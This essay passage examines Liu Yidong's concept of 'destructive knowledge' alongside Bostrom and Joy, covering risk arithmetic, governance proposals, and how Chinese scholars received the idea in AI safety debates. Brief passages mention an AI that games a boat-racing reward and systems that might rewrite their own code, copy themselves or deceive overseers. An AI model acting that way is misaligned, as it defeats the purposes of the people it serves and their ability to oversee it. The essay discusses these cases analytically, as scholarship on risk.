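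The history of nuclear weapons is evidence against Liu here. The basic science has been public for decades, yet Bostrom counts only nine states with nuclear weapons and no other group believed to have had them. Treaties and the scarcity of materials have limited the use of this knowledge even though it spread. Secrecy achieved much less. Bostrom cites the historian David Holloway's judgement that, without its spies, the Soviet Union would have needed only another year or two to build a bomb.

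Secrets are also harder to keep when more people know them. If ten laboratories each have an independent 10 per cent chance of publishing a dangerous result, the chance that at least one does is 65 per cent. With fifty laboratories, it is over 99 per cent. This favours Liu's wish to act before the discovery, but a ban on the research has the same weakness, because every laboratory would have to obey it.

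Biology may be closer to what Liu fears. In May 2020 a team in Switzerland reported in *Nature* that it could rebuild the COVID-19 virus from synthetic DNA. Liu takes this as proof that a virus made in a laboratory could harm the whole world. The method also let researchers study a new virus without waiting for a patient sample.

A good test would be how easily other people can repeat such work. If a small team could repeat it cheaply from the published paper, then producing the knowledge is close to arming whoever reads it. If they would also need rare skills or a cooperative DNA supplier, governments can still control how people use the knowledge once it exists.

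### Whether disaster is certain

If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.5 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a thousand years, and it approaches certainty after that. But if the yearly risk starts at 0.1 per cent and halves every decade, the first decade contributes about 1 per cent, the second about 0.5 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 2 per cent over all time.

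Liu says the odds of disaster keep rising, which could mean either that the chance of a disaster having happened grows over time or that disaster eventually becomes certain. The first is always true, even in the example where the chance never passes 2 per cent. Disaster becomes certain only if the yearly risk stays up or falls too slowly. If the yearly risk fell to 0.01 per cent and stayed there, the chance of disaster would still reach 63 per cent over ten thousand years.

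Liu's argument doesn't require the yearly risk to grow, but the risk must not shrink quickly towards zero. A growing stock of dangerous knowledge doesn't guarantee this, because the yearly risk also depends on defences, on who has the means to attack and on how governments behave. Bostrom's conditional hypothesis is weaker, and he says it does not mean civilisation is doomed.

Nobody has a reliable figure for the yearly risk, even for nuclear war. Bostrom cites one study of near misses that put the chance of the United States and the Soviet Union avoiding nuclear war below 50 per cent. That is a risk of more than 1.7 per cent a year if spread evenly over forty years. He also cites Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, two scholars of international security who thought the probability was always very low. Experts who disagree this much about a danger with decades of records can hardly be confident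 about engineered germs. Data on how much harm small groups can do over time, which Hanson asked for, would help more than another general argument.

### Market competition or weak governance

Liu blames the market economy that the West developed after the Industrial Revolution. He says it sacrifices the environment for growth and safety for innovation, and that competition makes both problems worse. Scientists win prizes for discoveries even if the applications cause disasters, and Silicon Valley companies prefer to build first and ask forgiveness later. He describes a "competition-mode trap", in which rivals focus on beating each other and fail to see that the way they compete is the greater threat to them both.

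The Soviet biological weapons programme, which had no shareholders or customers, is a hard case for this diagnosis. After signing the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, the Soviet state secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop and produce them. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed bad meat. Liu could answer that military rivalry drove the programme, since his idea of harmful competition includes arms races. But then the cause is rivalry between states, which is much older than the market economy.

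Bostrom's diagnosis fits the Soviet case better, because no authority could inspect Soviet laboratories or punish a violation. But the case also counts against the half of his remedy that relies on surveillance. The Soviet Union watched its citizens closely, and that did nothing to stop a crime committed by the state itself. Bostrom accepts that a state's control over its citizens does not restrain the state, and notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments very good at controlling their own people.

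The gene-edited babies are a more mixed case. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. He had founded biotechnology companies and wanted to be first, which is the behaviour Liu describes. In 2019 a Chinese court found that he had sought fame and profit and used forged ethics papers, and sentenced him to three years in prison. But this happened in China, where rules already forbade it, so weak enforcement was also part of the cause. The experiment also threatened the children, not humanity, so it is better evidence about the control of research than about catastrophe.

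Liu could reply that his diagnosis covers both cases, because he regards all modern science as Western science, wherever people practise it. But if "Western" describes every modern laboratory, no case from another country could count against his diagnosis, and it no longer explains why one country is more dangerous than another. This leaves the narrower claim that prizes, patents and military advantage reward speed more than safety. Researchers could test this by comparing accidents and rule-breaking in laboratories that work under different rewards.

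### Which remedy is feasible

Liu's main proposal is "hard ethics" (硬伦理), a set of binding rules for research everywhere. Researchers in fields such as synthetic biology, gene editing and strong AI would need a licence from a national or international authority. Anyone who broke the rules would lose their licence and could never again work or publish in the field. Each published result, including photographs and videos, would carry a code that traced it to a licensed author, and AI systems would help to delete results that had no code. The United Nations and other organisations would establish a single set of laws for the whole world.

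Liu would also require people to establish that they can control a technology's harms before developing it. He wants society to pay well for work that makes humanity safer, so that a group with money and talent has an interest in doing it. Joy expected scientists to report violations at their own expense. Liu's idea about pay is less dramatic than a lifetime ban but probably easier to put into practice.

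Liu himself gives reasons why hard ethics should fail. He argues that ethics and law cannot bind every laboratory in the world, but then proposes rules that would have to bind them all. He also says that correcting a great error usually requires people to agree about the problem, expect everyone to gain and act together effectively, among other favourable conditions. In his view, environmental policy has met only the first of these conditions, and the control of technological risk has met none. He proposes deciding by a deadline without waiting for consensus, but he doesn't explain who could impose such a decision on a powerful state.

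UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, is a partial precedent. It obliges every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups, so a worldwide duty is possible when the major powers agree. But each state writes and enforces its own laws, and many have done so slowly. The resolution also deals with weapons, and states would find it harder to agree on which research to forbid.

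Tracing codes would also miss secret weapons programmes and terrorists, because the codes apply only to what people publish, and neither group publishes its work. Bostrom's surveillance could catch a terrorist building a weapon, but it would restrict freedom far more, and a state could exempt its own programme. Strong global governance would prevent such exemptions, although Bostrom observes that states have not given up nuclear weapons despite decades of fear and more than ten trillion dollars in costs. Joy's relinquishment would be no easier, because it needs similar inspections.

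The three plans overlap in their most modest measures. Liu's licences resemble Bostrom's background checks and Joy's code of conduct. Governments could first apply such measures to a few kinds of laboratory and the companies that sell DNA. Bostrom warns that they cover only some dangers and may work only temporarily, but they don't require a world government.

### What delay costs

Liu argues for caution because trusting the pessimists wrongly would only delay technology, whereas humanity may lose its last chance to save itself if it trusts the optimists and they are wrong. He writes that a delay of a few decades makes little difference because people have a long future ahead of them.

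Decades of delay matter greatly to people who are ill now. Researchers estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* in 2022 that COVID-19 vaccines prevented at least 14.4 million deaths in their first year. Several of those vaccines depended on recombinant DNA methods, which are on Liu's list of destructive knowledge. If those methods had been paused in the 1970s for several decades, many of the people saved could have died.

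In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that each second of delay in settling space might lose an enormous number of possible future lives. But he concluded that someone who values those lives should put safety first, because cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. By that reasoning, Liu's delay of a few decades is trivial.

In the 2019 paper, Bostrom considers what he calls the "bleeding world hypothesis", that the world is already losing value quickly, for example because people are dying of old age. Waiting can also be dangerous. If other causes threaten civilisation with a 0.1 per cent risk each year, a thirty-year pause exposes it to a risk of about 3 per cent. If the new technology would reduce those other risks, the pause is worthwhile only if it reduces the danger from the technology itself by more than that.

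Bostrom went much further in a 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, about AI far more capable than people. He compared building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and found that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. If someone with 40 years to live could gain 1,400 years, accepting a chance of death as high as 97 per cent would still raise their life expectancy. Under many assumptions, he favours reaching that capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full use.

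But the 2026 paper counts only the interests of people who already exist, whereas Liu judges from the standpoint of humanity as a whole. Someone could accept the paper's arithmetic and still give up 1,400 possible years to keep the species safe. Evidence could help settle the dispute by showing whether a particular pause makes a technology safer, but it can't show how much future generations should count.

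### The cryptography discoveries of December 2026

A recent discovery in mathematics involves several of these disagreements. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both AI companies found them while testing unreleased models and reported them to the US government. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates. They say there is no immediate threat to the public, and that the weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics.

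Governments had already confirmed part of this. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported on 2 December that US agencies had warned of discoveries affecting cryptography in use, and that the National Security Agency wanted the most sensitive networks to switch faster. A day later, Britain's cybersecurity agency called the discovery new and valid, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

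It is unclear whether this is destructive knowledge in Liu's sense. Broken encryption could expose banks, hospitals and armies, but that is far less severe than a plague, and he sets no threshold for a devastating disaster. Joy would recognise a danger that needs no rare materials, although finding these weaknesses took some of the world's most advanced AI models. In Bostrom's terms, the methods are a data hazard, and even the announcement is an idea hazard, since capable people learn from it that there is something to find. Keeping the names of the algorithms secret makes the announcement less useful to them.

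Anthropic has published other findings of this kind. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a reduced version of a common cipher, neither of which affected systems in use. At the end of November, the company released a quantum attack on the new standards that would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). Anthropic publishes harmless results and withholds dangerous ones, so it controls the spread of knowledge but not its production.

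Continuing the research seems right for flaws in ciphers, because these weaknesses "have always existed". Giving up research can prevent the danger from an engineered germ, which doesn't exist until somebody makes it. But a flaw in a cipher is there whether or not anyone looks, and engineers can't replace the cipher in time if they don't know about the flaw. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's point that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies have an interest in saying so, but the point is sound for flaws of this kind. Controlling research at the source, as Liu and Joy propose, therefore works much better against new organisms than against existing flaws.

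The separate discoveries also suggest that the secret will not last. If five other laboratories each had an independent 20 per cent chance of finding the weaknesses in a given year, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 67 per cent. The true figure could be much lower. These two companies are among the leaders and probably use similar methods, so their results are not fully independent evidence that the weaknesses are easy to find. Outsiders can't make a better estimate without the dates the companies are withholding.

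Secrecy is still useful if it lasts long enough for people to replace the vulnerable systems. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at finding such flaws, because the move to new standards had already begun. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Many other organisations will take longer, and switching will not protect messages that an adversary has already recorded and can decrypt later.

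## How Chinese scholars received the theory, and its place in debate on AI safety

Liu's theory has circulated mainly within the philosophy of science and technology, a small academic field that Chinese scholars often call "dialectics of nature", after an unfinished manuscript by Friedrich Engels. The field's learned society and one of its main journals both use that name. In a 2020 article, Liu wrote that hardly any research in China focused on major technological risk, apart from a few articles explaining government policy. Of that article's 41 references, 16 are to his own work.

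A few of Liu's colleagues have adopted the concept. There is no known sustained critique that names him, though Chinese journals may contain one. The clearest arguments against his position come from a wider Chinese dispute over whether any scientific research should be off limits.

### Two scholars who adopted the concept

Two articles using the concept appeared in August 2020, in the same journal issue as Liu Yidong's own. In one, Liu Xiaoting argues that the "double-edged sword" is too crude a model for the most serious risks and proposes a "ruin" model (致毁模式) instead. He regards destructive knowledge as the most important kind of risky technology. He also accepts Liu Yidong's conclusion that the growth of such knowledge is irreversible, so nobody can rule out major technological risk.

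Liu Xiaoting wants strict laws and policies soon, but he thinks that complete protection would require a change of civilisation. He uses "culture" to mean the way a particular group adapts to its surroundings, and "civilisation" to mean a common standard for everybody. He places ordinary risk management, which deals with dangers one at a time, under culture. He thinks a danger to all of humanity calls for a "risk civilisation", whose members would want fewer possessions, attend more to the life of the mind and think of humanity as one community.

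Such a moral transformation could take centuries. In his article, Liu Yidong criticizes well-known works of ethics, including John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, for ignoring that some problems must be solved within a fixed time. A moral transformation without a timetable is open to the same criticism.

Liu Xiaoting is more convincing about causes. He names two main drivers of technological risk, the pursuit of profit and centralised political power, whereas Liu Yidong mostly blames the Western market economy. Including centralised power makes the Soviet biological weapons programme much easier to explain. Liu Xiaoting also draws a more hopeful lesson from nuclear weapons. He observes that the nuclear powers quarrel constantly but do not talk of attacking one another, and that they cooperate to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Russia's nuclear threats since it invaded Ukraine in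 2022 have weakened the first of these observations.

The other article applies the theory to AI. Wang Yanyu (2020), in *人工智能风险研究* ("Artificial Intelligence Risk Research"), credits Liu with the claims that AI could threaten human safety well before it surpasses human intelligence in every respect, and that AI could itself produce destructive knowledge. Wang works at Liu's institute, and the same institute project on the social risks of technology funded both articles, so his support is not independent.

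Wang's evidence varies in quality. In one of his cases, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race. This is a good small example of a system pursuing something its makers did not intend. He also lists the 2019 crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in Ethiopia as a case of AI out of control, but the flight software involved followed fixed rules and did not learn.

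His most useful idea is to distinguish two meanings of "strong AI". He doubts that a machine will ever become conscious and decide to control humanity, and he thinks that possibility belongs more to philosophy than to science. He thinks a more serious possibility is a system that can change its goals or form new ones and then act on them, which he calls "strong AI2". He describes seven routes to it, none of which requires consciousness or a human wrongdoer. For example, systems might learn from one another, rewrite their own code, or behave differently when they apply what they have learned in an unfamiliar setting.

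Wang agrees with Liu that ethical promises do not hold. In July 2018 about 2,400 researchers and developers from more than 90 countries signed a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. Two months later Russia, the United States, South Korea, Israel and Australia opposed formal negotiations on such weapons at a UN meeting in Geneva. But Wang's remedy is more modest than Liu's worldwide rules. He thinks an agreement between two or a few companies would be worthwhile if it were detailed enough for engineers to follow. It would not bind anyone outside it, but companies could start without waiting for a treaty.

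### A committee for technological risk

In March 2022 the Chinese Communist Party and the central government issued an opinion on strengthening the ethical governance of science and technology, and a series of academic meetings followed. On 3 September the Chinese Society for Dialectics of Nature held one on the ethical governance of "current major technological risks", which is Liu's term. The society's committee on technological risk governance and human security organised it jointly with the committee on the philosophy of the future and development strategy.

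The subject therefore has institutional support in China. Liu's part in it is less clear, because the editor's note in *Studies in Dialectics of Nature* about the meeting does not mention him. The journal printed a group of papers from this and other meetings that year. The first, *科技异化新态势下伦理治理的新精神* (roughly "A New Spirit for Governing Alienated Technology"), by Wang Tianmin and Gao Jianzhu (2022), does not cite Liu either.

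Wang Tianmin and Gao reach conclusions close to Liu's without using his concept of destructive knowledge. They blame the worship of novelty, the pursuit of profit and rivalry between states, and they want firm limits on high-risk research. They base their argument on Marx and the Confucian classics.

### Whether science has forbidden zones

Chinese philosophers were already arguing in the early 2000s over the slogan "science has no forbidden zones" (科学无禁区). Both sides accepted that some technologies should be off limits, but they disagreed about whether any basic science should be.

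Jin Wulun, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, defended the slogan. In *百年科学伦理的演进与当前的论争* ("The Progress of Scientific Ethics in the Past Century and Present Disputes"), Jin (2003) argued that science only seeks to understand the world, whereas technology serves practical ends. He concluded that people should be cautious about technology but should not blame science for what technology does. He would have allowed scientists to study human cloning, but not yet to implant a cloned embryo.

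Jin also argued that nobody can judge in advance whether a finding will do harm, because it takes research to find out. Liu's research-ban dilemma starts from nearly the same premise, that people cannot recognise dangerous research long before the discovery. Jin concludes that the research must go ahead, while Liu concludes that researchers should first show they can control the harm. Jin's policy is reasonable if people can still act once research has revealed a danger, but it fails if the danger arrives with the finding.

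Philosophers in Jin's field had once condemned relativity, quantum mechanics, cybernetics and the resonance theory of chemical bonds as bourgeois or idealist, and he also did not want them to repeat that mistake. This history raises a problem for Liu's proposal to let an authority ban people from a field for life. Liu's test is destructive power rather than ideology, but officials would have to apply it, and his 2020 article describes no right of appeal.

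The two men also interpret the history of biotechnology differently. Jin treats the 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research as a classic success, because it drew attention to the risks and led to rules that helped the field in the long run. Liu cites the scholar Gao Lu, who compared the 1975 Asilomar conference with a 2015 Washington summit on human gene editing. She found that biotechnology had advanced enormously in those forty years, while society's ability to cope with it had hardly improved. Both views can be right, since rules that worked for one technique in the 1970s may not have prepared anyone for the next.

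Han Yuehong took a position between the two camps in *科学真的无禁区?* ("Does Science Really Have No Restricted Areas?"), written in about 2004. Han thinks science has forbidden zones, but that they depend on researchers' methods, not on what they might discover. Han's main example is the Nazi doctors who immersed prisoners in ice water or left them naked in the snow to learn how much cold a person can survive. They carried out about 400 such experiments on nearly 300 people, and 80 to 90 died directly from the cold. The method was a crime even though the results might have been useful to medicine.

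However, Han would not forbid research just because somebody might misuse the results. The Human Genome Project could help people discriminate against those with unfavourable genes or make genetic weapons, but it could also lead to cures. Han would place the controls where scientists begin turning knowledge into technology. On this view, people have no reason to regret Einstein's research on mass and energy, though they may well regret the Manhattan Project.

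Liu replies to both that discovery leads to use, so limiting technology means limiting science too. Wang Tianmin and Gao repeat figures that seem to support him on the time from invention to application: 84 years for the steam engine, 65 for the electric motor, 35 for radio, 6 for atomic energy and 1 for the laser. But the list leaves out slower cases. Researchers showed in 2012 that the CRISPR system could cut DNA at a chosen place, and regulators first approved a treatment based on it in 2023. Eleven years leaves time for the kind of control Han wants, although only six passed before He Jiankui edited human embryos and brought about a birth.

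Han's rule would also restrict more research than it first appears to. It forbids methods that endanger people's lives or their environment, so it could rule out making a flu virus more contagious, because the virus might escape from the laboratory. Liu would also forbid the experiment, but because of the knowledge it produces. They would disagree about work that is safe to do but has dangerous results, such as publishing a virus's genetic sequence.

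An official Chinese text also partly supports Liu's view. In 2007 the Chinese Academy of Sciences asked scientists to assess every possible consequence of their work, and to change or even stop it if they found a danger. Those who could not decide alone were to suspend the research and warn the public. The text leaves the judgement to the scientist's conscience. Liu quotes it as a standard that licence holders should have to meet.

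### What Liu says about AI

AI is a minor subject in Liu's 2020 article, where it comes up mainly in his proposal for licences and his doubts about deterrence. He also described four "dilemmas", two of which bear directly on AI. In the "bullet train" dilemma, society carries on while people argue about a mistake, instead of stopping to correct it. In the "magic ring" dilemma, advanced technology puts great power within easy reach, so that "small people and robots" can make enormous mistakes.

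By 2024 AI had become Liu's leading example. In an article that year in *Philosophical Analysis*, he says that the sudden growth of AI and the weak response to it have brought humanity into a "high-risk society". He proposes two ways of thinking as a remedy. The first, "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维), means planning for the worst case, and he uses it to justify a decision when experts have debated a danger without agreeing. The second is the "reconsideration" (审度) of science, which he takes from the philosopher Liu Dachun. He had already described it in 2020 as a plural and tolerant third attitude to science, alongside defending it and criticizing it.

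Bottom-line thinking lets people act without agreement, so it is hard to combine with reconsideration, which Liu values partly because decisions are made by consensus. The two could work in sequence, with an emergency limit first and a broader discussion later, but somebody would need the power to impose the limit.

Liu's aims are also in tension. He blames the Western model of development for the crisis, and the Chinese abstract says that a better model would speed up the building of a "world science centre", a phrase Chinese scholars use for the country that leads world science. The English abstract leaves this out. Liu could say that a leading country with safer habits would set an example, but elsewhere he calls a race to lead a trap.

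Liu did not invent bottom-line thinking. Xi Jinping used the phrase in a January 2019 speech to senior officials about preventing major risks, and other scholars have since applied it to AI. Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, applies it in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From Second-order Control to Fourth-order Avoidance"), which takes an AI "Chernobyl" as its worst case. Weng asks for safety thresholds, spare capacity for when something fails, and enough transparency to establish who is responsible for an accident. These proposals are easier to turn into engineering rules than Liu's general call for caution.

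### Whether the concept fits AI

The concept of destructive knowledge fits some dangers of AI well. A chatbot that explains how to make a pathogen spreads such knowledge, and a model that works out a new method of attack produces it. The cryptography findings of December 2026 show that AI systems can make dangerous discoveries. Liu's licences would need to cover the people who run such systems as well as the experts in each field.

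Liu's concept is harder to apply to an AI system that pursues harmful goals of its own. His definition includes the core knowledge behind any product that leads to devastating disaster, so the methods for building such a system would qualify. But he decides what belongs in the category by asking how much damage military or malicious use could do. That test leaves out an AI that causes a disaster because its training gave it the wrong goal, since such a disaster requires neither kind of use.

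Liu partly fills the gap by naming robots, along with criminals and extremists, among those who might use destructive power to do evil. He does not explain how a robot would come to have evil aims, which engineers would need to know to prevent it. Wang Yanyu's account of systems that form new goals is more helpful, although he too says little about how to stop them.

Liu's premise that knowledge cannot be unlearned also applies to AI. A company can delete a model, but not the published methods for training it. If it has released the model for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies either. A downloaded model may also supply some of the tacit knowledge, or practical skill, that a written recipe leaves out. This would weaken the protection that comes from most people lacking that skill.

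Some Chinese scholars think comparisons with nuclear technology mislead people about AI. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argue in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy") that the comparison hides differences in what the two technologies are and how they affect security. They say it also encourages people to see only a new Cold War between China and the United States and overlook everyone else.

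Liu avoids the second mistake, because he worries about companies, hobbyists and terrorists as well as states. He comes closer to making the first. He says AI weapons do not depend on scarce materials, which is true of copying a finished program. But training the most capable models takes advanced chips and huge data centres, which governments can find and count. Control is therefore easier before a model is trained than after it is released. This supports Liu's wish to act early, though the reason has more to do with hardware than with knowledge.

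### Other Chinese warnings about extreme AI risk

Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at another institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause of at least six months in developing AI more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. He told the journalist Shen Qiusha (2023) that large models could turn a potential risk into a real one within weeks, and that companies were rushing to build them but few explained how they would prevent harm. He thought six months would be too short to deal with the risks but better than no preparation. That July he told the UN Security Council that humans must always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

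The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Chinese and Western scientists. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Yaqin started them in October 2023. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants proposed red lines for AI systems. No system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people to design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive the people who oversee it. The red line on weapons closely matches Liu's concept, but his concept hardly covers those on copying, power and deception, which concern what a system does by itself.

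The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, returned to misuse by people. In *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research reports the participants' warning that, on current trends, groups with limited technical ability could have some of a state's cyberattack methods within a year. This warning matches Liu's fear about individuals and small groups, and its one-year timetable makes it possible to check.

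China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee released in September 2025, similarly warns that AI could cause a loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The framework treats AI as a means of obtaining such knowledge and does not call for scientists to stop producing it.

Chinese engineers have paid more attention to the machine's motives. In *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* ("Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence"), Liu Yuqing, Zhang Yuhuai and colleagues (2021) trace the danger to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and autonomous consciousness that people cannot control. They propose judging a system by its abilities, motives and behaviour, and giving it human values. They also want China to train more researchers in strong AI. Liu Yidong would license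 such researchers and might stop their work, whereas these engineers expect strong AI to arrive and want to prepare for it.

Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University, questions whether AI will remain a tool that people use, as Liu's concept and most writing about technology assume. In *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* ("Reflections on the Continuity View of AI"), Yang (2025) rejects the idea that superintelligence would be only the last step in a steady improvement of tools. He sees one break where AI changes from a tool into an agent and another where it becomes a knower in its own right. If he is right, "knowledge that people could use" describes the danger too narrowly, because AI would also know things and act on them.

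None of this shows that Liu Yidong influenced the Chinese debate on AI safety. The abstracts of the articles by Weng, by Su and Jia, and by Liu Yuqing and colleagues don't mention Liu Yidong or destructive knowledge, though abstracts seldom name their sources. Han and Jin don't mention him in their essays on forbidden zones. Wang Yanyu, who makes the most direct link between Liu Yidong's theory and AI, is his colleague.
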